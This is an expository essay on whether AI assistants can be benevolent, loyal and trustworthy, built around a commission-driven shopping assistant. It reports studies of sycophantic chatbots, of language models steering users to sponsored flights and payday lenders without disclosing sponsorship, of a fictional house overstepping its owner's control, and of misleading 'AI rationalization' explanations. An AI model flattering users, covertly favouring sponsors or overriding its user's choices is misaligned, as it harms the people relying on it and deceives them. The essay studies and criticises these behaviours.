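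### Displaying goodwill and measuring it

The project made more progress on displaying benevolence than on detecting it. The team built prototype software, called a Human Social Interface, to control the warehouse robots' social behaviour. Atkinson lists the kinds of signal such software can send. For example, a robot might convey a "can do" attitude by looking directly at relevant objects, relaxing its face, tilting its head up and leaning forward.

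He insists that these signals must reflect something true about the robot. A robot should display confidence only when an internal check finds that it has the knowledge and experience for the task. Atkinson and Clark call signals that induce trust without reflecting the robot's actual state "dangerous and deceptive puppetry".

Engineers can check a robot's display of confidence fairly easily by comparing its stored knowledge with what a task requires. It is much less clear what state a program, or which part of it, would have to be in for a display of concern to be honest. The project drew up a preliminary map between the belief structure and the internal states of autonomous systems. It also tried to devise ways of measuring those states, but Atkinson concedes that this "proved to be too difficult to complete" with the understanding available at the time.

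The lack of measurements of machines' internal states was a serious gap, because without them nobody could check whether a machine had disclosed its harmful dispositions or whether its friendly manner corresponded to anything inside it. There was only a fairly detailed account of what makes people see benevolence in machines, which a dishonest manufacturer could use as easily as an honest one. Researchers have since made some progress in reading the internal states of language models.

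### A formula for benevolence

Later researchers tried to define benevolence mathematically, so that a machine could reason about it. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, worked at Delft University of Technology on teams of people and machines. They define trust as a belief about trustworthiness:

T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))

Here T(x, y) is the trust that x places in y, TW_y(x) is how trustworthy y actually is towards x, and B_x means "x believes". Trust is appropriate when x's belief about y's trustworthiness matches how trustworthy y actually is towards x.

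The definition improves on earlier ones by covering more than a machine's capabilities. Lee and See's idea of calibration concerned only capabilities, whereas the Delft researchers also count benevolence and integrity. Under their definition, a user who fully trusts a capable assistant that serves somebody else's interests trusts it inappropriately. The definition also improves on earlier ones by making trustworthiness depend on who is trusting the machine. An assistant can therefore be benevolent towards the sellers who pay for it but not towards the buyer who uses it, and a single trustworthiness score would hide this difference.

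They also want machines to estimate how much people trust them. Their example is a car that gives its driver instructions and takes over in dangerous situations. If the car estimates that the driver doesn't find it intelligent, it might start giving reasons for its instructions. Centeio Jorge and colleagues write that a machine could correct a person's trust by altering its own trustworthiness "or simply how it lets the human perceive it". Changing only the perception is harmless if it brings the person's belief closer to the truth, but otherwise it is the puppetry that Atkinson and Clark warned about.

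To put a number on benevolence, the Delft researchers borrowed a formula from Urbano and colleagues, the only computational model of benevolence they could find. It uses the history of agreements between two parties:

benevolence = ½ρ + ½(V/n)

V is the total value of the past agreements and n is presumably their number. The other term, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the running total of value has risen with the number of agreements. The formula needs at least two past interactions, so it would be useless to a disaster victim meeting a rescue robot for the first time.

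It also doesn't distinguish between the two shopping assistants. Suppose every good purchase has a value of 1. After 99 good purchases, V/n is 1, and ρ is also 1 because the total has risen by the same amount each time, so both assistants get a perfect score for benevolence. If the commission-driven one then buys the mediocre vacuum cleaner, a purchase with a value of 0, its score falls only to about 0.995.

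The Delft researchers did not thoroughly evaluate their definitions, and they doubt that benevolence develops between people and machines as it does between people. They also left open how a machine or a person would form accurate beliefs about the other's trustworthiness. The borrowed formula bases beliefs about benevolence on a record of results. It would need a different kind of input to distinguish the assistants before the bad purchase, such as what each does when an inspector changes the commission.

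## The user's benefit and loyalty to the user

The formula that the Delft researchers borrowed needs a value for every past purchase, so somebody has to decide which purchases were good for the user. Asking her may give the wrong answer, because she may be delighted with something that is bad for her or annoyed by good advice. The user's benefit is what serves her interests, which may differ from what she asks for or later approves of.

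### One request, five vacuum cleaners

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things a machine could follow when it acts for someone, five of which concern only that person. Suppose a user with a carpeted flat and a bad back tells her shopping assistant to order the cheapest vacuum cleaner. Each of the five could lead the assistant to order a different one.

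| What the assistant follows | What that means | What it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally says | A $9 gadget for sucking crumbs out of keyboards |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | The cheapest model that can clean a carpet, at $60 |
| Revealed preferences | What her past behaviour suggests she prefers | A $200 model from a famous brand, because she nearly always buys famous brands |
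| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and well informed | A heavy $90 model, because the $60 one needs $40 of new filters every year |
| Interests | What is best for her | A light $120 model that won't hurt her back, although she would choose the heavy one even after hearing about the risk |

Hardly anyone wants a machine to follow instructions literally. Gabriel mentions a program that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by circling without ever finishing the race. It is much better for the machine to do what the user means, but she may be mistaken, as she is here about the filters.

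An assistant can observe a user's revealed preferences, but they are hard to interpret because many different sets of preferences would explain the same purchases. A user may buy famous brands because she likes them, or because shops list them first. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel adds that people who have had little in life may learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that a system can't serve people well just by giving them what their clicks suggest they want.

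Correcting for ignorance removes many of these errors, but a rational and well-informed person can still want something that is bad for her. The remaining standard is her interests. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want, since most accept that things like health, security, relationships and autonomy make a life go better.

A user's autonomy limits what an assistant may do for their own good. *Breaching the Future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019) tells a story in which the automated house of a man named Donald sends his car away for recycling overnight, orders him a bicycle, and tells him that cycling will help with his cholesterol. The exercise may well be good for Donald, but losing control over his own car is bad for him. The shopping assistant can serve its user's interests more easily, by telling her that the $90 model is heavy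 and letting her decide.

Anyone can check whether an assistant followed a clear instruction, but the maker of a commission-driven assistant could defend almost any purchase as in the user's interests. So the readings of her request that come closest to her benefit also make a dishonest maker hardest to catch.

### When users approve of what harms them

Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. It makes benefit hard to measure by asking users, because they rate sycophantic systems highly.

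On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

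Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had used user approval in training the model and again in deciding whether it was ready. A model that had learned to win approval against users' interests would do well at both stages, whether or not it was aiming at the ratings themselves.

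OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. The company concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether a model meets such goals, and it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how flattering answers affect people. They first checked how common such answers are, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a dilemma and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer had behaved badly. Eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should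 take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

In the main experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

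Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot, rating its answers as better and saying they were 13% more likely to return to it. They credited it with good character because it had agreed with them. They gave it higher marks for moral trust, a measure of belief in its integrity, and often described such chatbots as objective or honest.

These results don't establish that flattery left people worse off. The comparison chatbot criticised its users, so criticism may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often read neutral answers as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. However, the effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in dilemmas from the Reddit forum where the community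 had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. By one measure, people with the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. The harm from flattery therefore looks smaller when it is compared with neutral advice instead of criticism, though the two teams measured different things.

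Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Users can benefit from being understood and comforted. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users describe ChatGPT's validation as a kind of therapy, and one credits it with real improvements in a woman's mental health. Others found its praise meaningless because it would validate anything. Comfort becomes sycophancy when it deprives the user of something more important to her, such as an accurate view of a quarrel with her sister.

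### Whose interests a purchase serves

A loyal assistant puts the user's interests first when they compete with those of its maker, a seller or a sponsor. A flattering assistant can fail its user without favouring any sponsor, although flattery that brings people back also benefits its maker.

Nilsson and colleagues found that people raise this question without much prompting. They presented Donald's automated house to 32 people in two discussion workshops. Participants first saw a version in which everything worked, with a fridge that restocked itself and heating that needed no attention. In the second version, windows opened seemingly at random and Donald paid for deliveries he didn't want.

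A participant whom the researchers call John imagined that the washing machine had broken and the house had ordered a spare part from a particular supplier. He said the part might wear out sooner than others, and the choice might be "in the best interest of the guys who made the washing machine". The owner would clearly understand that the house bought a part because the machine had broken, but that would not explain why it chose that particular part.

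Another participant asked who was behind the advice to replace Donald's car, and whether the motive was to sell cars. Participants wanted to know the system's agenda and the business model behind it, and were no more interested in how the software worked than in what goes on inside a gas boiler. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, cites research that supports this concern with motives, since trust based on someone's integrity implies less threat of opportunism than trust based on competence.

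The participants were university staff and visitors to a technology festival, and Nilsson and colleagues had designed the scenarios to provoke them, so the study can't show how common the worry is among people who buy washing machines. It does explain why owners may still be uneasy about a system that gives honest reasons for its actions.

### Fiduciary duties

People who hire a lawyer or depend on a trustee have the same worry, so the law makes lawyers and trustees fiduciaries, who must act for the benefit of another person, the principal. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test for personal AI agents, lists several works that use fiduciary law and ethics to discuss agents serving a principal, including Aguirre and colleagues (2020), Benthall and Shekman (2023) and Kolt (2025).

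The traditional duties can be applied to autonomous systems fairly easily. A duty of care would require a shopping assistant to compare products competently and order boots in the right size. A duty of loyalty would forbid it to favour its maker or a seller over the user unless she knew about the conflict and agreed to it. Since a program has no money to pay damages, both duties would in practice have to bind the company that runs it.

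It is less clear who the company would owe these duties to. A traveller who opens the chat window on a booking site hasn't hired the assistant, and the site pays for it. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* suggests that merchants run a separate, openly commercial agent. This would help here because the buyer would know that the merchant's agent doesn't work for her.

A client normally has to prove a loss to win damages for carelessness, but an agent who secretly takes a commission from the other side of a deal generally has to hand it over even if the client lost nothing. By this standard, the maker of the commission-driven assistant would already be in breach during the first year, when every purchase was as good as a devoted assistant's. The contract with the sellers would be enough evidence, so a court wouldn't need to examine the program.

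A contract proves that the maker had a conflict of interest, but not that the assistant acted on it. An assistant could also favour a seller without any contract, perhaps because of its training. To find out what a system does when interests conflict, somebody has to test it in that position.

### Choosing between a traveller and an airline

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models from seven families. Each model played a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from a few airlines. The system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see, encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. When a user asked for help choosing a flight, the model had two to offer, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's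 bias toward a particular airline wouldn't distort the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models also recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

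In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, much as an inspector might with a shopping assistant. They described each model's choices with the formula

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s)

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the user's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ converts the total into a probability. The number α measures a model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. The model gives more weight to what the extra cost would mean to this user when β is higher, and to what the company would earn when γ is higher.

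Most models responded to the user's side of the formula, but they responded less consistently to the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20%. A system aiming at the company's profit should push the expensive sponsored flight harder as the commission rises. Many of these models behaved more as if they had been told only that the company preferred certain airlines. This is only weak evidence against a profit motive, because a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to respond.

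A model can still do the user a lot of harm. When the user had enough money only for the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the one she couldn't afford in 21% of trials on average. Telling a model to act solely in the customer's interests often made it less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but it usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini more likely to do so, often in more than 90% of trials.

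In another experiment, the user had already chosen an ordinary flight and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers from any model, so all of them would have passed a test of accuracy. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of cases. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user towards whatever pays.

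The researchers wrote the prompts, so these are not rates for any real booking site, and newer models may behave differently. However, the basic result has survived a replication. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. In an early attempt, the language model classifying the answers kept running out of space before it reached a verdict. This produced a figure of only 4.7%, which made the models look much more loyal to the user than they were.

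Maier and colleagues also found that sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the ten models, and to zero for OpenAI's two, if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models were evidently able to serve the traveller when she asked in the right way. But a user has to suspect a conflict before she thinks of asking, and most of Salvi and colleagues' readers noticed nothing.

The table also does not protect a user who needs a different kind of help. In a further test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The user described being in financial distress, so a comparison of three bad loans would not have helped them much. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 out of 1,000.

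An assistant can also fail its user when its maker has no stake in the purchase. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents that shop on websites whose owners profit when the agent chooses a worse product. The test keeps the user's needs the same, changes the site's incentives, and records whether the agent still buys the best product for her. The sites use tricks such as drip pricing, which reveals fees one at a time. According to *SovereignPA-Bench*, agents bought the best product far less often under such conditions. This is a failure of ability, and it needs a different remedy from disloyalty.

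### Advertising and disclosure

General-purpose assistants now face commercial pressure. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

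An advertisement next to an answer doesn't have to affect the answer. The experiments with flights and e-books concern a more troubling arrangement, where the same model gives the advice and promotes the product. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* notes that OpenAI's stated principles emphasise honesty, minimising harm and user agency. Advertising is compatible with those principles as long as sponsors don't influence the advice.

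Where sponsors do have influence, the usual remedy is disclosure, which fiduciary law also requires. Salvi and colleagues tested this by warning one group of readers that the chatbot would promote some books and labeling each of those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of readers who had no warning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the readers weighed the warning and decided that the books looked good anyway. But if disclosure barely changes what people choose, it does little to protect them from a company's conflict of interest.

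### Limits to loyalty

An assistant that always put its user first could do a lot of harm to other people. A user might ask it to tell a shop, falsely, that her vacuum cleaner never arrived, so that she can get a refund and keep the machine. This might well be in her interests. Gabriel makes the same point with theft, which may benefit a person even though she isn't entitled to steal. Some people also want to hurt others, and an assistant devoted to their wishes would help them. Flattery also harms people other than the user. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in a conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

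For this reason, Gabriel ends his list with values, meaning what an agent morally ought to do. He wants to keep the user's wishes but set bounds on them. One model is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they like unless it harms someone else. Human fiduciaries already work within such bounds. A lawyer owes her client loyalty but may not lie to the court for him, and we don't consider her disloyal when she refuses.

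This limited loyalty answers most of the objection. The assistant must rank the user's interests above the commission, but it may not cheat the shop. Hard cases remain because almost every purchase affects someone else, and Gabriel leaves open how to weigh the claims of other people, future generations and animals.

Limits on loyalty to the user also give a dishonest maker another way to hide its motives. An assistant might refuse to order from a cheap rival shop, saying that the shop treats its workers badly, when the real reason is that the shop pays no commission. An inspector could test this by having the shop start paying a commission. If the objection was really about the workers, the assistant should still refuse.

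In the version of the scenario that Nilsson and colleagues showed to their workshops, Donald's house replaces his car with an electric one to reduce the household's carbon footprint. Other people benefit from lower emissions, but that doesn't entitle the house to give away his car. A limit on loyalty only restricts what the house will do for Donald, such as when it refuses to help him pour old engine oil into a river.

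## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

A lawyer may put her client first because she cares about him or because she has accepted a duty to him. Some philosophers hold that a machine can neither care nor accept a duty, so a user can rely on a shopping assistant but can't trust it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust, unlike reliance, depends on the motives or commitments of the trusted party.
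2. Machines have neither motives nor commitments.
3. Therefore, people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

As Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, a person who wishes us harm is untrustworthy, but on the sceptical view a machine is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Neither word applies to machines on this view, so denying that they are trustworthy is not a criticism of them.

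The argument became a public dispute in 2019, when a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. But he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh later repeated the objection in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, but praised the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness.

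### Disappointment and betrayal

The premise that trust depends on motives owes much to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, giving them the chance to let us down or betray us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he was not keeping to his routine for their sake.

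Baier also describes a shopkeeper whose customers worry about poisoned food. They can rely on him to take precautions because he cares about his profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of higher profits. The maker of the commission-driven shopping assistant may likewise wish its users well, but stop if a manufacturer doubles the commission.

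But goodwill is not enough for trustworthiness. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. She means well, but nobody entrusted her with decorating the nursery. The automated house that gave away Donald's car to improve his cholesterol also went beyond what it had been entrusted to do.

Karen Jones develops the premise by adding that the trusted person must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) illustrates this kind of view with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the law is in force, but they have no reason to trust him.

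Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. We may say we trust a shelf to hold our books, but we don't blame it for falling, because it made no commitment to hold them. As Stamatiou and Karakonstantis explain in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, to be trustworthy in some respect, a person only has to keep her commitments, which may be implicit. If the maker of the shopping assistant advertises it as working for the buyer, the maker has made a commitment, whatever anyone at the company feels about the buyer.

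Many philosophers have gone further than Baier and held that reliance is not trust unless betrayal is possible. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, defines trust this way. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* disputes this with the example of a journal editor. An author who misses a deadline lets the editor down, but one who finishes the promised paper and sends it to a rival journal may have betrayed the editor, because their joint project required loyalty. An assistant that orders boots in the wrong size is like the late author, while one that buys a mediocre vacuum cleaner for the commission is more like the author who sent the paper to the rival.

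### Trust without goodwill

If trust doesn't require goodwill, the sceptical argument fails at its first step. At least three accounts of trust don't require goodwill, but they differ in how well they distinguish the commission-driven assistant from the devoted one.

Russell Hardin's account of trust is the most natural one for a business. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he describes trust as "encapsulated interest". On this account, I trust you because you value our relationship and want it to continue, which gives you an interest of your own in taking my interests into account.

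Hardin's account of trust requires more than interests that happen to coincide. The commission-driven assistant's interests coincided with its user's during the first year, but it did not consider her interests, so on that account she would have had no reason to trust it even then.

A shrewder maker could program its assistant to consider whether the user might leave. Suppose that her future purchases are worth $200 to the company, and there is a one in ten chance that she would notice a bad recommendation and cancel. A bad recommendation then costs the company $20 on average, so it will resist an extra commission of $15 but accept one of $30. More generally, serving her badly pays whenever

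g > q × V

where g is the extra commission, q is the chance that she notices and leaves, and V is the value of her future custom. The company's interest in keeping her protects her well against obvious failures, such as boots that don't fit. It protects her much less against subtle steering, which most of Salvi and colleagues' readers failed to notice. It also gives no protection on the last purchase before she closes her account, when V is zero. The devoted assistant would choose just as carefully then as before.

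C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, so someone trusts a thing when she relies on it without stopping to question it. Zanotti and colleagues compare this with a view that Ferrario and colleagues developed for medical AI. On that view, a doctor first relies on a diagnostic program while monitoring its performance, and she trusts it once she stops monitoring it.

People can trust machines in this sense. But after a year of good purchases, a user might stop checking either assistant, so the account doesn't distinguish between them.

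Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its functions. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they distinguish between functions that come from the designer's intentions and those that come from a history of successful performance. On their account, a machine with strong dispositions to fulfil both kinds of function is as trustworthy as a machine can be. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it.

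Because this account concerns dispositions, it covers what an assistant would do if the commission doubled. But somebody has to decide what the assistant's function is, a difficulty this account shares with Lee and See's notion of purpose. The designers built the assistant to earn commission, but its record of success is ambiguous, since users kept it because it bought good products and the company kept it because it made money. If its function is to earn commission, it remains trustworthy when it buys the mediocre vacuum cleaner, but if its function is to serve the buyer, it has been untrustworthy since the first day.

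Hardin's account and Simion and Kelp's account show that trust can be more than a prediction from past results without requiring affection. The premise that trust depends on motives or commitments therefore holds only if a motive can be any standing reason to serve the user.

### Whether machines have motives

Ryan argues that machines lack two things that trust requires. An AI system may have programmed motivational states, he writes, but it feels nothing, so it can't care about the person who relies on it. It also can't bear moral responsibility, and pretending that it can would help the companies behind it escape blame.

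Ryan applies this to an imaginary robot chauffeur. Its owner tells it to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital, but it refuses because its job is to protect the passengers. The owner feels let down, but Ryan holds that the robot could only disappoint him, since its program left it no alternative. That reason is weak by itself, since it would also count against trusting a nurse who is incapable of neglecting a patient. Ryan's points about feeling and responsibility are stronger. He was writing about systems built for limited tasks, but a more versatile system might also feel nothing.

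In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) describe trusting someone as expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons. For example, we trust a data scientist if we expect her to collect a representative sample because she wants to avoid bias. They argue that AI can't be trustworthy because it doesn't recognise anything as right or wrong.

Both papers leave room for machines to have aims in a weaker sense. Ryan allows for programmed motivational states, and Dorsch and Deroy accept that a machine can have intentions on a minimal definition. The premise that machines have no motives therefore combines at least three claims: that they feel nothing, bear no responsibility, and have no aims. The first two may well be true. But whether the assistant switches to the mediocre vacuum cleaner depends on its aims, and the sceptics have given little reason to think it has none.

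The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives one reason to think that a machine does have aims. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* quotes his method, in which an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this predicts its behaviour well, the thing is an "intentional system", and the observer doesn't have to settle whether it has an inner life.

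*Interrogating artificial agency* explains that Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of making sense of a system. An observer can apply the laws of physics to it or ask what it was designed to do. For a thermostat, knowing the design is usually enough. A shopper can't trace how her assistant gets from thousands of product pages to one vacuum cleaner, but if she knows it is trying to earn the commission, she can predict which one it will buy.

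Dennett's recipe can justify treating the assistant as having some aim, although its first-year purchases don't reveal which one. The recipe's predictions also have to keep working. *The Embodied Hijack* argues that the approach depends on the stability of the underlying system, which a living body provides and an artificial system may not. An assistant's maker could change its aims overnight with an update, making predictions based on last month's purchases useless.

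Páez, in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, doubts that Dennett's approach suits robots, because it assumes that the system is rational and nobody has given a solid definition of rationality. Present-day systems can depart from even a loose definition, and they pick up biases from the people who train them. This is a good reason not to expect robots to have rational goals. But an observer can also attribute an irrational aim to a machine if that aim predicts what the machine will do. Páez notes that we do this with people who knowingly act against their own good.

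Páez also questions whether people really attribute minds to robots. Participants may pick up the idea from researchers' questions, and brain-imaging studies conflict. Some found more activity in areas linked to inferring intentions when a robot was more humanlike, but another found no such activity however humanlike the robot looked. This evidence is about observers, so it can't settle whether a machine has aims.

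Páez's more troubling point is about engineers who make it easier for people to see robots as having minds. One technique, which its inventors call "AI rationalization", explains a machine's behaviour as a person might explain doing the same thing, without trying to describe how the machine reached its decision. He remarks that this in a sense creates "lying robots". A commission-driven assistant built this way could say that it chose the vacuum cleaner for being light and easy on the back. A user who judged the assistant's aims by what it said would be wrong, so she needs to look at what it chooses.

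*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* replies to Ryan more directly, objecting that he applies requirements from relations between people to machines without showing that they belong there. It favors accounts that base trustworthiness on a system's technical capabilities, along with ethical principles and the contracts the system has to uphold. Technical capabilities alone would show only that a system is reliable, and the commission-driven assistant has plenty of them. The contracts are more useful for judging this assistant, because it can't take commissions and uphold an agreement to put the buyer first.

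### Trusting the assistant and its developer

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, agree with sceptics that AI systems lack the psychological states needed to betray anyone. They still think it makes sense to speak of trusting assistants, because these systems are complex and opaque and can act without step-by-step instructions, which leaves users uncertain about what the assistants will do.

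Uncertainty alone can't be what separates trust from reliance. A farmer may be uncertain whether it will rain, but he doesn't trust the clouds. The more useful part of the account is its list of what has to be true for a user's trust to be well placed:

- The assistant has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do.
- The assistant is aligned with the user's values and interests.
- The developer is competent to build such a capable assistant.
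- The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

"Alignment" here covers both integrity and benevolence from Mayer and colleagues' model. Including the developer means that people can hold the motives and commitments that the sceptics say machines lack.

It also separates failures that look alike to a user. In one of the paper's examples, a medical assistant learns from a Reddit forum where people without medical training discuss illnesses, and it gives convincing but unsafe advice, though its developer may have meant well. In another, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to her taste, but its developer designed it to favour hotels and airlines that paid for access to her. Better training data would help in the first case, but the second requires a change in the developer's incentives.

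Users can rarely check any of this, because the developer knows far more than they do about what the assistant optimises for. Manzini and colleagues call a user's trust justified if her evidence gives her good reason to think the assistant trustworthy. Justified trust can still be misplaced. They also warn that unjustified distrust does harm, particularly if it causes groups disadvantaged by earlier technologies to miss out on useful assistants.

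They want evidence from three levels. The last column of the table applies their proposal to the commission-driven assistant.

| Level | Examples of evidence | What it could reveal about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tests throughout development, monitoring after release, studies of how users respond | Whether its choices follow the commission |
| Organisational practice | Published commitments, internal review, testing by teams independent of the builders | Whether the maker has promised to keep sellers' payments out of its choices, and checks that it does |
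| Outside governance | Audits, regulation, ways for users to seek redress | Whether the maker's contracts with sellers are consistent with that promise |

Each level makes up for a weakness in the one before. Testing the design isn't enough because developers can't foresee every way people will use an assistant. A company's own procedures may fail under commercial pressure, and Manzini and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the tobacco companies that misled smokers about the health risks of smoking. Outside governance is also imperfect because one company may train the underlying model while another builds the assistant, and it can be unclear which is responsible for a failure. The evidence can therefore indicate that an assistant is trustworthy but never fully prove it.

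All six researchers worked for Google, which makes assistants. That gives them an interest in showing how users could come to trust such products, although the outside scrutiny they demand would apply to Google too. They leave open how much testing is enough and whose values an assistant should follow when the user's own are harmful.

### Confidence without trust

A patient at an unfamiliar hospital knows nothing about her doctor's motives, but she can still expect good care because licences, professional norms and the law govern what doctors do. Manzini and colleagues, following earlier philosophers, call this attitude confidence, or "assured reliance". It rests on beliefs about the rules and institutions around a person and doesn't require beliefs about their motives.

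The stronger the assurances, the less the patient has to trust the doctor. Manzini and colleagues think confidence is a better attitude than trust when we can't form beliefs about someone's motives, especially if their interests could legitimately conflict with ours. A shopper is in this position with a company that sells shopping assistants. If an auditor had access to the company's contracts and the law made the company return secret commissions, the shopper could use the assistant without deciding whether the company cares about her.

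Confidence also avoids a difficulty with Ryan's advice to trust the company and merely rely on its product. Ryan acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether we can trust an organisation or only the people in it. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted that trust in groups makes sense, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to them. If she was right, trusting a developer makes no more sense than trusting its software, but a shopper can still be confident in an audit.

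However, assurances work only if people have reason to trust the institutions that give them. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise frameworks that treat trust as something to engineer and certify. They draw on African communitarian philosophies such as Ubuntu, in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. In their view, trust in AI is a moral relationship with the people who develop and deploy it, and it grows when developers work with a community over a long time. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that meets every formal standard.

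This is a good reason not to treat distrust as a fault in the user. But a developer could spend years building a warm relationship with a community and still accept commissions that its members know nothing about. A close relationship can't replace an audit, though it makes one more useful if the community helps decide what the auditors look for.

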